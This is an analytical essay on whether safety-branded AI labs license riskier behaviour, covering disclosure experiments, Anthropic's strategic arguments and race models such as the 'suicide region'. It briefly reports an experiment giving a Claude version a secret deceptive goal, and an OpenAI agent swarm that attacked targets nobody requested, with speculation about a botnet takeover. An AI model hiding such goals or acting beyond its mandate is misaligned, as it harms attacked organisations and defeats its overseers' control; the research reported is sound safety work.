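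Norms may explain some of the disagreement. Ordinary participants who played financial advisers, whom people expect to be self-interested, tended to give more biased advice after disclosure. Those who played medical advisers, whom people expect to put the patient first, tended to give less biased advice. Professional financial and medical advisers also typically became less biased. Disclosure seems to remind people of the norms they think apply. By that reasoning, publishing a model's dangers should make a lab more careful if its staff think their job is to protect the public, and less careful if they think their job is to beat other labs.

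Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, doubt that the favourable experiments apply to ordinary life. They argue that disclosure works best in lab experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the discloser is lying on purpose. This is a fair objection to experiments about obvious lies, but it doesn't explain why real professionals gave better advice.

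Disclosure might also lead people to avoid conflicts of interest. After three experiments, researchers concluded that disclosure can succeed if it motivates professionals to do this, partly because having nothing to declare can signal integrity to customers and regulators (Medical Xpress, 2014). An AI lab is less able to avoid its conflict, because it would have to give up either selling its technology or judging that technology's safety.

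Reputation might restrain a lab instead. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran another coin-jar experiment, in which agents had a reputation with clients to protect. Reputation curbed self-serving advice, but only when the agents didn't have to disclose their conflict of interest. If this generalises, a lab that publishes frank warnings could make its reputation less of a restraint.

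People can also do much less with a warning about AI than with a disclosed conflict of interest. A buyer who learns that her estate agent profits from a high price can lower her offer, but someone who reads that a model might help cause a catastrophe can't protect herself by discounting the claim. A lab's staff may still feel that they have done their duty by warning her, but with even less justification than Cain's advisers had.

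### Good works in companies

In *License to Ill*, Ormiston and Wong (2013) looked for licensing in large firms. They predicted that companies that had treated the people they affect responsibly would later be more likely to treat them irresponsibly, and they proposed moral credits as the mechanism. According to Sean Nealon, writing for the University of California, Riverside, the data matched the prediction, and the pattern was stronger in firms whose chief executives tried to present a moral image.

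That last finding looks especially relevant to safety-branded labs, whose leaders talk about responsibility in public. It also agrees with *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, the meta-analysis that found licensing mainly in people who knew others were watching.

Wong called the result "very counterintuitive", but it could have several mundane explanations. A growing company gives more to charity and also has more factories, suppliers and employees, which create more opportunities for misconduct. A chief executive who presents himself as a moral leader invites journalists to look for hypocrisy, so his company's misconduct is more likely to become public. Researchers can adjust for a firm's size much more easily than for how closely people scrutinise it.

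The order of events doesn't show that good works cause misconduct either. *The Conditional Effect of CEO Organizational Identification on the CSR-CSIR Interrelationship*, a conference paper, notes that the relationship may run in both directions, since irresponsible firms may later do good to make up for their misconduct. A company that alternates between the two for years will show misconduct after good works, even if the good works didn't cause it.

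Critics often supplement such data with famous scandals. *CSR, moral licensing and organizational misconduct*, a conceptual review, cites Volkswagen and the energy company Enron. Volkswagen reported substantial efforts to make its fleet greener before its misconduct came out. Enron's chief executive, Kenneth Lay, was a leading philanthropist, and the review describes him as building up moral credit that the company later exchanged for irresponsible behaviour.

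But nearly every large company publicises its good works, including those that never have a scandal, so looking only at companies that had one cannot show that the good works contributed to it. Enron's case also has a simpler explanation that doesn't involve its philanthropy, which is that the analysts had conflicts of interest. Cain uses Enron as an example of such conflicts, noting that it paid investment banks $323 million in underwriting fees between 1986 and 2001. Less than a month before Enron filed for bankruptcy, 11 of the 16 analysts who followed the company still recommended buying its stock.

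An experiment can avoid these problems because the experimenter decides which workers learn about a company's good works. The economists List and Momeni ran one with people hired to transcribe text. Nautilus' *Why Doing Good Makes It Easier to Be Bad* quotes their conclusion that corporate social responsibility "induces workers to misbehave on another dimension that hurts the firm". Of these studies, this one is closest to a lab's situation, because the employer did the good deed and the workers were doing a real job.

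Licensing isn't the only way to read this result. Nautilus describes the transcribers as cheating their employer in order to give more to charity. If so, the charity served as an excuse for the cheating itself, and the workers didn't need to feel that they had earned anything beforehand. The cheating also harmed the company, whereas a lab employee who became careless about public safety would be harming outsiders, perhaps while working very hard for her employer.

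### How far the findings apply to an AI lab

The most important similarity between safety-branded labs and licensing experiments is probably the audience. People seem to license themselves mainly when others have seen them do good, and lab staff have a reputation among friends, recruits and governments. But a participant in an experiment typically faces one person for a few minutes, and that person has no reason to check up on her. A lab has critics who follow its decisions for years and compare them with its promises, which makes it riskier for the lab to rely on its reputation.

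Little money was at stake in the experiments. Cain's participants received $7.50 for taking part, and an adviser could gain at most $5.50 more by misleading the estimator. A person with shares in an AI company has far more to gain, and might talk herself into a risky decision without any licence. The possible harm is much greater too, which should make the decision harder to excuse. We can't tell from the coin-jar experiments which of these differences matters more.

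The experiments were also brief. Most ended in one session, although the dieting study contacted its participants again after a week. People at a lab may still be relying on a sacrifice that its founders made several years ago. Ormiston and Wong's data come closer to that timescale, but they can't show causation.

Publication bias affects the four lines of research unevenly. The average licensing effect shrinks greatly after correction for it. That is a good reason to doubt the experiments on worse alternatives and on the group's good record, which come from the same period and use similar methods. It is a weaker reason to doubt that disclosure can bias advice, because that finding has been directly replicated, though the replication doesn't show that licensing was the cause.

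In these experiments, the participant who earned a licence was usually also the one who used it. But at a company, one team may write the report on a model's dangers while an executive who contributed nothing to it decides whether to release the model. The report would license the release only if someone else's warning made the executive feel relieved of responsibility. That would require Kouchaki's effect and Cain's at the same time, and neither of them tested the combination.

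## How have AI labs argued that someone worse would build it?

Lab leaders have defended building dangerous AI with four arguments, which they and their critics often treat as one. The first two are that a worse developer would otherwise build it, either a rival company or an authoritarian state. The third is that safety research needs frontier models (those at or near the highest capability reached so far). The fourth is that a careful company can lead competitors to adopt its standards, which Anthropic calls the race to the top. These arguments depend on different facts, and most don't require the lab to be in first place.

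| Reason for building | What would have to be true | Position the lab needs |
|---|---|---|
| A worse rival lab would lead | The rival really is less careful, and whoever gets there first shapes what follows | First, or close enough to overtake |
| An authoritarian state would lead | The state could get there, and this lab's work helps keep it behind | The country must lead, but the lab needn't |
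| Safety research needs frontier models | Neither weaker models nor access to other companies' models would do | Near the front |
| Race to the top | Rivals copy the lab's caution, and this outweighs the speed the lab adds | Near the front, though leading helps |

### OpenAI and Google

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, emailed Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The two helped found OpenAI that December, and the email became public years later through Musk's lawsuit against the company.

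Altman assumed that someone would build advanced AI. He proposed a non-profit through which the technology would belong to the world, so his worry about Google seems to have been mostly about who would own AI, and less about who would be careful with it. Concern about the dangers did not clearly set the companies apart later on, either. Ethics Unwrapped, a programme at the University of Texas, notes that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed public warnings about AI in 2023, so a lab that claims to be more careful than the others needs evidence beyond its leaders' worries.

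Musk later made a weaker argument. In a 2024 New Yorker article cited by Ethics Unwrapped, Andrew Marantz reported Musk's view that as long as someone is going to build artificial general intelligence, he might as well try to be first. This argument no longer depends on Musk being more careful than others, so a reckless developer could use it just as well. It is the replacement excuse, the claim that refusing makes no difference because somebody else would do the same thing.

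### Anthropic's founding case

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Council on Foreign Relations that he and the colleagues who left OpenAI with him to found the company had expected models to keep improving even when they cost $10 billion to train, with serious consequences for the economy and national security. He said OpenAI's leadership generally accepted this, so the founders didn't leave over a disagreement about how powerful AI would become.

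Amodei told TIME in 2024 that his decision to leave OpenAI came down to "trust, and having the same values". Someone who spoke with him at the time he left told the magazine that he distrusted Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. OpenAI had itself begun as an alternative to Google, and Amodei now wanted an alternative to OpenAI. This could happen again, because anyone who distrusts the leaders of the existing labs has a reason to start another.

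In its 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety*, Anthropic said its founders thought that AI might matter as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions, that its impact could begin within a decade, and that they weren't confident it would go well. Those are good reasons to work on AI safety, but people can also do that in academia or government, so a lab needs a further argument for building frontier models.

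Dubach (2026), a commentator who worked through a dozen of Amodei's interviews, summarises the argument as being that safety-minded labs have to be at the frontier because powerful AI is coming whether or not they are there. This conclusion also depends on the premise that their presence changes something. A lab could change things by reaching a decisive technology before a worse rival, learning things about safety that it couldn't learn otherwise, or influencing its competitors.

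Anthropic's history gives some support to the claim that AI is coming anyway. According to TIME, the company finished training the first version of Claude in the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly because Amodei wanted to avoid setting off a race. About three months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and the race began without Anthropic. That's fair evidence that one company can't prevent a race by waiting a few months when a rival is already close. It's much weaker evidence on whether the field would have moved as fast if nobody had founded Anthropic.

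### Studying dangerous models

Jared Kaplan, another of Anthropic's founders, told Vox in 2023 that the difficulty of running experiments on frontier models held back safety research the most. The reporter had sat in on a meeting about one such experiment. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, wanted to give a version of Claude a secret goal, such as using the word "paperclip" as often as possible, and see whether standard training would remove the deception. Kaplan warned him not to assume that the deception would survive, since a model might drop clumsy deception because it's inefficient. Hubinger replied that if it did disappear, he couldn't be sure he had tried hard enough to produce it. They could hardly settle this without running the experiment, and a more capable model might behave differently from a weaker one.

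This defence assumes that researchers can't get access to such models without building them. That assumption is becoming less secure, partly because of Amodei's own proposals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called on every frontier company to give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, including to its training processes. If companies agreed, people could study the most advanced models without working for one of the companies racing to build them. Unlike someone in Hubinger's position, though, they probably still couldn't order a new training run to test a hypothesis.

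A lab that builds models for this reason only has to be near the front, since a model a few months behind the best one should show most of the same problems. Anthropic could have chosen to stay slightly behind. A summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, headed *What could be more topical on the EAF*, describes one critic's claim that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that it would release only "second-best" models. By March 2024 its Claude 3 was, by some measures, the most capable publicly available model.

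Amodei's more recent comments weaken the case for building ever stronger models for research. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. But he calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

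If he's right about the 2023 models, they were less useful for studying alignment than Kaplan's remark suggests. If he's right about today's models, researchers already have much of what they said they needed and could learn a great deal before anyone trained a stronger one. Amodei himself thinks an extra year or two of such work could greatly reduce the risk.

### Authoritarian states

Amodei has increasingly described the worse developer as a country. *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025) committed the company to advancing America's lead in AI. That December, he visited Washington to repair strained relations with the White House. *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* (Jones, 2025) reported that Anthropic and President Trump agreed on the importance of America and its allies "winning the AI race". A company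 trying to win over an administration will naturally stress whatever they agree on, so these statements are weak evidence of how much the argument influenced Anthropic's decisions.

In June 2026 Anthropic published a post about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. Anthropic granted that slowing this down would be good, but warned that a slowdown that "lets the least cautious actors catch up technologically" could "leave everyone less safe", as quoted in a Bloomberg column in Mint. "Least cautious actors" could mean a Chinese project or an American competitor. The difference matters because Congress can regulate an American company, whereas restraining China takes diplomacy or export controls.

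In the September essay, Amodei argues more specifically that projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would run the risks that American companies are "carefully preventing". Even if those projects kept control of their models, he thinks they could use the models to dominate democracies militarily, for instance with AI-driven drones.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks what it means to lead in AI. One country might have the best model for mathematics problems while the other has more robots in its factories. Better drones also require minerals, components, engineers and supply chains, not just a model with high benchmark scores. An overwhelming American lead might also give China a reason to move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects before the advantage became permanent.

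Bauschard also accuses Amodei of inconsistency for warning that AI may escape human control while assuming that Chinese AI will obey the state. This criticism is less convincing, since Amodei considers both the possibility that China might lose control of its AI and the possibility that it might keep control and use it. Amodei's claim that American companies are carefully preventing the risks is weaker, because the same essay describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. It also says that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

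If Amodei is nevertheless right about China, the United States should have advanced AI companies, but it already has several. To justify Anthropic's own participation, he would also have to show that the country would lose its lead without Anthropic, or that Anthropic contributes something the other companies don't.

### Why slow down now?

For years the good-actor argument served as a reason not to slow down. Amodei now wants the whole industry to slow down, and he gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI has drastically sped up progress since roughly the summer of 2026, and progress might outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The second is his alarm at the OpenAI swarm, whose attacks reached the AI company Hugging Face. The swarm did little damage, but he thinks an equally misaligned and more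 capable one could cause a catastrophe, and that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers).

His plan still assumes that a careful company shouldn't slow down much by itself. The step he committed Anthropic to taking alone, letting in the evaluators, allows outsiders to check a company's conduct but doesn't limit its pace. Limits on speed come with the later steps, when companies in democratic countries coordinate with government support and democracies then seek agreements with authoritarian governments. Bauschard reports that Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects.

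On this view, a careful developer with a lead can slow down and use the extra time to work on safety. But this also gives everyone a reason to race first, so that they have that time later.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) moves from voluntary coordination to legislation, which would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He says Anthropic has taken some first steps of its own. He still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not get there first, that AI has great benefits, and that people can build it safely.

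Only the first of those reasons is about someone worse, so the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in a review of the November essay, wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. If he would, the dispute is about whether such an agreement can be reached. If he wouldn't, China isn't his deciding reason, and he should defend the other two on their own. Mowshowitz guesses that Amodei would oppose even such a pause. He also thinks America's lead is larger than Amodei believes, which would leave more room to slow down even without an agreement.

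### The race to the top

The "race to the top" argument doesn't depend on competitors being worse. Amodei told TIME in 2024 that Anthropic wasn't claiming to be the good guys among bad ones, and that it wanted to "pull the ecosystem in a direction where everyone can be the good guy". This requires competitors who respond to pressure, whereas the argument about a worse rival is strongest when they don't, because a company that will never improve is the one most worth beating. Someone who uses both arguments about the same competitor has to think it careless enough to be dangerous in the lead but responsive enough to follow a good example. Some companies may well fit that description, but fewer than would fit either argument alone.

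In his November essay, Amodei describes the race to the top as a company proving that careful development can work, so that competition for staff and customers pushes its rivals to do the same. He denies that it means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". His main example is recruitment. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and many joined because of some responsible practice. He asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has sometimes seen the same effect with customers and the media.

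Amodei writes that a company operating in this way could make the overall risk from AI lower than if the company didn't exist. He says this theory led to Anthropic's founding, and that the company's record "validates the overall strategy". He also concedes "a real tension", because the leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He says Anthropic has tried to manage this tension for six years, imperfectly and with many mistakes.

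The story about recruits supports only one side of that comparison. The claim about overall risk also depends on how much sooner dangerous models have arrived because Anthropic was competing, which the story can't show. Mowshowitz adds that applicants who want to fit in at Anthropic may cite a practice to improve their chances of being hired, which would mislead other companies about how much recruits care about it.

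The evidence that rivals copy at least some practices is better. In 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied the release of more capable models to stronger safeguards, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind later released similar policies. Mowshowitz criticises Anthropic harshly in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, but also credits its policy with prompting the other labs' policies and with shaping SB 53 and the RAISE Act, state laws in California and New York. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a long critique on the forum LessWrong, CA23 (2026) also grants that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

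But copying a written policy is much easier for a lab than delaying a model. The race to the bottom has also affected Anthropic, which was meant to counteract it. When the company rewrote the policy in February 2026, it cited competition as a reason for dropping a commitment not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous.

### "You can't do safety from second place"

On 29 September 2026, Trump hosted AI executives at the White House. The same day he published an accord on safety practices, which Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe in *AISN #83* as voluntary commitments by six companies, including Anthropic. The Korea Times' *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026) reported that Trump described the AI race as mainly a contest with China, with a winner, a loser and no "second place". Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic CEO cites AI benefits and risks after White House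 meeting* quotes Amodei telling reporters afterwards, "As the president has said, whoever wins AI, wins," and adding that "we can win safely if we do this right".

The remark "you can't do safety from second place" comes from the aftermath of that accord. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by Mowshowitz, reproduces a list of complaints about Anthropic by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, who attributes the remark to the company without naming a speaker. Amodei answered Calvin publicly and at length. By Mowshowitz's account, Amodei accepted that this item and two others "could have been handled better", so he doesn't seem to have disputed that someone at the company said it.

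Trump had used the words "second place" about China that day, so the speaker may have been echoing him and talking about countries. If so, the remark is a short version of the argument about authoritarian states and has no bearing on whether Anthropic has to stay ahead of OpenAI. Calvin evidently took it as a comment about the company, since he listed it beside Anthropic's computing deals and its spending on faster AI research.

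If Calvin's reading is correct, the remark conflicts with a footnote in Amodei's November essay. There he wrote that, contrary to a common assumption, the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading, but "just doesn't work quite as powerfully". He had sounded more emphatic in his October reply to Calvin, writing that the forces behind the race are "hugely more effective if the company practicing them is at the frontier".

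Those two statements are compatible, because a company in second place can still be at the frontier. Anthropic would lose most of its influence if it fell far behind, but only a little if it slipped from first to second. So the race to the top gives Anthropic a strong reason to stay near the front but only a weak reason to lead. To justify leading, that weak reason has to outweigh the extra acceleration that Amodei admits comes with it.

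### Two races at once

Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence in order to race to the top, and that its example encourages other companies to do both. He considers Anthropic's own standards "woefully inadequate". If he's right, even a completely successful race to the top would only raise every company to an inadequate level of caution, and they would reach the dangerous models sooner. He also points out that Amodei admits Anthropic could run the race to the top from second or joint first place.

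Amodei's reply to Calvin is the closest he has come to answering this. He argued that many of the things Calvin criticised follow from a strategy Anthropic has held for years, and that the sacrifices it has made for safety far outweigh the items on Calvin's list. Mowshowitz accepts that those sacrifices were substantial, although he thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. But they show only that Anthropic will sometimes make sacrifices for safety, which a company in second place could also do.

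Aiming for second place is also difficult in practice, because a company can't control its position very precisely. It doesn't know what its rivals will release or when. If it holds back too much, it may lose the customers whose money pays for computing power and the recruits whose preferences are supposed to influence everyone else. So a lab can reasonably aim to be near the front and accept that it will sometimes lead, but this doesn't justify trying to stay ahead.

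CA23 doubts that Anthropic's behaviour fits Amodei's description. Judging by what the company does, CA23 thinks its strategy is to race as fast as possible to the most capable AI it believes it can control, pause to use its lead for alignment research, and then complete the "intelligence explosion" (a rapid, self-sustaining rise in AI capability). This strategy is very close to the rushing that Amodei denies, and unlike the race to the top, it only works for a company that is well ahead. CA23 expects Anthropic's lead to be less than a month, which would leave hardly any time for the research.

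### The charge of circular logic

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported his view that both companies cared more about beating each other and their global competitors than about safety. The Bloomberg columnist in Mint then described Anthropic's justification as "some of the most unfalsifiable circular logic to ever come out of Silicon Valley". Anthropic says that AI might kill a great many people but builds it anyway, arguing that being more cautious would be more dangerous. The columnist concluded that nothing can make Anthropic stop by that logic.

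The argument can be self-fulfilling, though it isn't strictly circular, because whether less careful developers would catch up if Anthropic slowed down is a question of fact. If Anthropic speeds up because OpenAI might get ahead, OpenAI can give the same reason for speeding up, and each then makes the other's fear more accurate. Amodei's call for coordinated limits is a reasonable answer to that problem, because limits that bind everyone would give each company much less reason to fear the others.

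The complaint that the argument is unfalsifiable is harder to answer. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz replies that he sees no explanation of why Amodei thinks Anthropic can build it safely or is confident that he would notice if it couldn't.

Thompson (2026), in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, contends that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it "license to aggressively favor its business". This charge about Anthropic's motives is close to the idea of moral credentials, and it could be true even if less careful developers would catch up.

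The Bloomberg columnist also asks why an intelligence explosion would make everyone safer if it happened at Anthropic first. Anyone who argues that a worse rival would build it has to answer this, because the argument depends on the first developer having a decisive influence. Amjad Masad, who runs the software company Replit, told the columnist he doubts this. He expects bottlenecks that will take years to solve, and if he's right, being first would matter much less.

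Amodei answers that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build AI. He rejects the idea that developers are rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. In his view, a careful company can test its safeguards, look inside its models, and hold a model back when something seems wrong. Mowshowitz agrees that carelessness can make the risks much worse, and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice. But he thinks Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that competent work and moderate caution will be enough for much more powerful systems.

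How good the argument looks therefore depends heavily on how hard it is to make AI safe. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic is great if the problems are difficult but solvable with its methods. If they are much harder than that, even a careful company that builds the AI first will fail.

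## When does a more careful developer lower the overall risk by joining?

A careful lab can make catastrophe less likely by reaching a dangerous technology before a careless rival does, or by getting its rivals to copy its precautions. It can also make catastrophe more likely, by giving everyone another competitor to beat. Whether its entry helps on balance depends on five quantities:

- *p* is the chance of catastrophe if a rival gets there first.
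- *q* is the chance of catastrophe if the careful lab gets there first.
- *s* is the careful lab's chance of getting there first.
- *n* is how far the risk from rivals falls because they copy the careful lab.
- *a* is the risk that the faster race adds, whoever wins.

If the lab stays out, a rival wins and the risk is *p*. If it joins, it wins with probability *s*, and the risk is then *q*. Otherwise a rival wins, and the risk is *p* − *n*. The faster race adds *a* in both cases, so the total risk is:

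*sq* + (1 − *s*)(*p* − *n*) + *a*

That total is lower than *p* only if:

*s*(*p* − *q*) + (1 − *s*)*n* > *a*

Suppose, as an invented example, that the risk is 20% if a rival wins and 15% if the careful lab wins. The careful lab has a 25% chance of winning, and its entry adds 2 percentage points of risk. If rivals copy nothing from it, joining raises the overall risk from 20% to 20.75%, even though the lab is safer than they are. If they copy enough to lower their own risk from 20% to 18%, joining lowers the overall risk to 19.25%.

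With these numbers, the lab needs just over 1 point of imitation to justify joining. Without imitation, it would need more than a 40% chance of winning. A lab that probably won't win therefore has to argue mainly that other labs will copy it.

Imitation also makes winning less valuable. Once the rivals are 2 points safer, the careful lab is only 3 points safer than they are, so raising its chance of winning from 25% to 35% lowers the overall risk by just 0.3 points. If its effort to win speeds up the race enough to add more than 0.3 points of risk, it does more harm than good.

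The inequality assumes that a rival will build the technology if the lab stays out. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) disputes this, writing that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable", because regulation rewards some uses of a technology and punishes others. With even a 10% chance that nobody else would build it, the risk without the careful lab is 18%, and joining raises it to 19.25% despite the imitation.

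The value of *p* also depends on which rival the newcomer displaces. A safety-minded lab recruits people who care about safety, many of whom would otherwise have worked at the next most careful company. If the newcomer mostly wins where that company would have won, its advantage is smaller than a comparison with the worst lab suggests. Losing those people may also make that company less careful, which counts against *n*.

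### When every lab thinks it is the careful one

The people who estimate *q* usually run the lab. If the heads of five labs each believe that theirs is the most careful, at least four of them are wrong, and each could discover this by hearing the other four make the same claim.

That more modest belief may be true of several labs at once, since they can all be more careful than the company that would otherwise lead. Together they can still do harm. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one careless company working alone carries a 20% risk, and four groups are each thinking of starting a lab that would carry a 15% risk. Each new lab adds 2 percentage points by speeding up the race, every lab is equally likely to win, and no lab copies another.

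Each group compares itself with the existing company. A group that joined would have a 50% chance of winning and would be 5 points safer, which would lower the risk by 2.5 points, more than the 2 points its entry would add. The risk falls to 19.5% if only one group joins, but rises to 20.7% if two do and 24% if all four do. The groups are right about how careful they are, but each wrongly assumes that no other group will join.

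The second group could have avoided the mistake by including the first group in its calculation, but it may not know about the first group or may distrust it.

The argument's first premise is also hard to test, because the argument can be self-fulfilling. Without a new lab, the existing company might have slowed down, run out of money or accepted regulation. A close competitor gives it a reason to hurry, so its behaviour after the new lab arrives is poor evidence of what it would have done otherwise.

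For the same reason, founding a lab and keeping it open are different decisions. If rivals have already sped up, closing the lab won't undo most of that, so keeping it open may be right even if founding it was a mistake. Joe Carlsmith's judgment that the world without Anthropic looks worse could be correct about closing the company today but wrong about founding it.

### Racing to the precipice

The value of *a* in the inequality is a guess, but economists and philosophers have modeled how competition produces it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI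 then works with a probability equal to that team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity". A team with zero enmity doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The teams reach an equilibrium when none of them can do better by changing only its own safety level. Take the case where no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. By cutting safety slightly, a team becomes a little more likely to overtake the others, which matters more to it the greater its enmity. But it also makes its AI more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway. These two effects balance when:

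safety = maximum capability ÷ (enmity × number of teams)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Adding teams reduces safety because each team is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making its own victory dangerous.

Armstrong and colleagues derived similar formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table shows the results of all three formulas for an example in which maximum capability is 2, meaning that the most skilled team's advantage over the least skilled is twice what a team could gain by dropping every precaution.

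| What the teams know | Risk with two teams, enmity 1 | Risk with five teams, enmity 1 | Risk with five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 45% |

The risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor anyone else's. A team that knows it is weak knows it can win only by cutting corners. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team can see how close the runner-up is, and it takes fewer precautions the closer the race. If enmity between teams is low and capability matters little, making capabilities public can be safer than having each team know only its own, but neither is safer than ignorance.

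Extra teams lower the risk in one case, when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With a maximum capability of 4 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%. Actual AI companies are probably closer to the case where capability is public, since they can test each other's released models. In that case, extra teams always add risk.

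This model can't show whether a careful newcomer helps, because it doesn't include one. All the teams want the same things and would take the same precautions in the same position, and none of them learns from another's example. In the inequality's terms, Armstrong and colleagues estimate *a* while setting both *p* − *q* and *n* to zero. They also treat a contest of many years as a single choice.

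The enmity term still applies to safety-branded labs because if staff come to think that a particular competitor must not win under any circumstances, they have a reason to take fewer precautions themselves. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust and encouraging teams to merge, but founders who leave one lab to start another increase the number of teams and perhaps the enmity between them.

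### The suicide region

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper that first appeared in December 2025, asks why the prospect of an enormous disaster doesn't make competitors wait. Two players are each ready to deploy an AI. It will be safe with some probability, and if it isn't, both players suffer the same catastrophe. In the simplest version, the winner takes the whole prize:

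leader's payoff = (chance of safety × prize) − (chance of catastrophe × its cost) − cost of deploying

follower's payoff = −(chance of catastrophe × its cost)

The catastrophe term is the same whether a player leads or follows, so it cancels out of the comparison. Leading is better whenever the chance of safety times the prize exceeds the cost of deploying, however bad the catastrophe would be.

With invented numbers, suppose the AI has an 80% chance of being safe, each player would lose 100 in a catastrophe, and deploying costs 10. Leading beats following when the prize is worth more than 12.5, but the leader expects a net gain only when it is worth more than 37.5. Tan calls the range between these thresholds the "suicide region". With a prize of 20, the leader expects to lose 14 and the follower expects to lose 20, so both rush to lead. If each player would instead lose 200 in a catastrophe,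 the suicide region widens, because the second threshold rises to 62.5 while the first stays at 12.5.

This result depends on the assumption that the other player will deploy. If both held back, neither would lose anything. Tan starts from the premise that someone will build it anyway and derives how a rational player would respond. He acknowledges this, describing the rival's acceleration as the default once a race is under way. He contrasts his model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), who study the choice before the race begins and find that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of going first.

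Tan then considers a player that believes its own AI is safer than its rival's, a case he calls "benevolent preemption". Leading gains an extra benefit, the "saviour premium", equal to the difference in safety (*p* − *q* in the inequality) times the cost of a catastrophe. In the example above, a player that thinks its rival's AI has only a 70% chance of being safe has a premium of 10. That covers the whole cost of deploying, so the player would rather lead even if the prize were almost worthless.

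The potential harm from a catastrophe now affects the decision again, but it makes the player deploy sooner. The people who worry most about AI and think worst of their rivals have the strongest reason to rush. Tan cites Amodei, Altman and Musk as leaders who have justified acceleration this way.

A developer reduces the risk by deploying first if it is right that its rival is less safe and about to deploy. But if both developers think they are the safer one, both deploy earlier, after less safety research. Tan assumes that research makes a safe AI more likely, with diminishing returns. If, for illustration, ten years of research gave an 80% chance of safety, his formula would give 70% after about seven and a half. In that example, a race that brought deployment forward by more than about two and a half years would outweigh a 10-point advantage in safety.

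In Tan's model, the players differ in how safe they believe they are, but neither can influence the other's precautions, and a catastrophe harms both equally. The winner-takes-all assumption is especially important, because if the follower were guaranteed half of the prize, neither player would gain by rushing. That assumption doesn't describe the market so far, in which companies have fallen behind, caught up and earned a great deal of money, but it may better describe the arrival of much more powerful AI.

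He also predicts that a limited disaster wouldn't slow the race, since the prize for winning would be just as large. That looks slightly too pessimistic, because Amodei gave the attack by OpenAI's agents as one of his two reasons for wanting the industry to slow down. However, his call for a slowdown doesn't mean the race has slowed.

### What rivals have copied

Neither of those models includes imitation, which determined the outcome of the invented example at the start. The best evidence for imitation is the spread of published safety policies, which Anthropic says it hoped to encourage with its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic was the first company to publish such a framework, and 11 others have since followed, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance institute GovAI.

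Anthropic can take only part of the credit for this. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that the twelve frameworks they examined followed an international AI safety summit in Seoul in 2024, so governments played a part too. But a government can more easily ask companies for such a document when one of them has already written it.

Stelling and colleagues scored the companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would have scored 54%. Anthropic scored 75% for having an executive responsible for risk, while the median company scored zero. Companies have therefore copied the idea of a safety framework much more than they have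 copied each other's best practices. However, the scores measure only written commitments, and a company may behave better or worse than its framework suggests.

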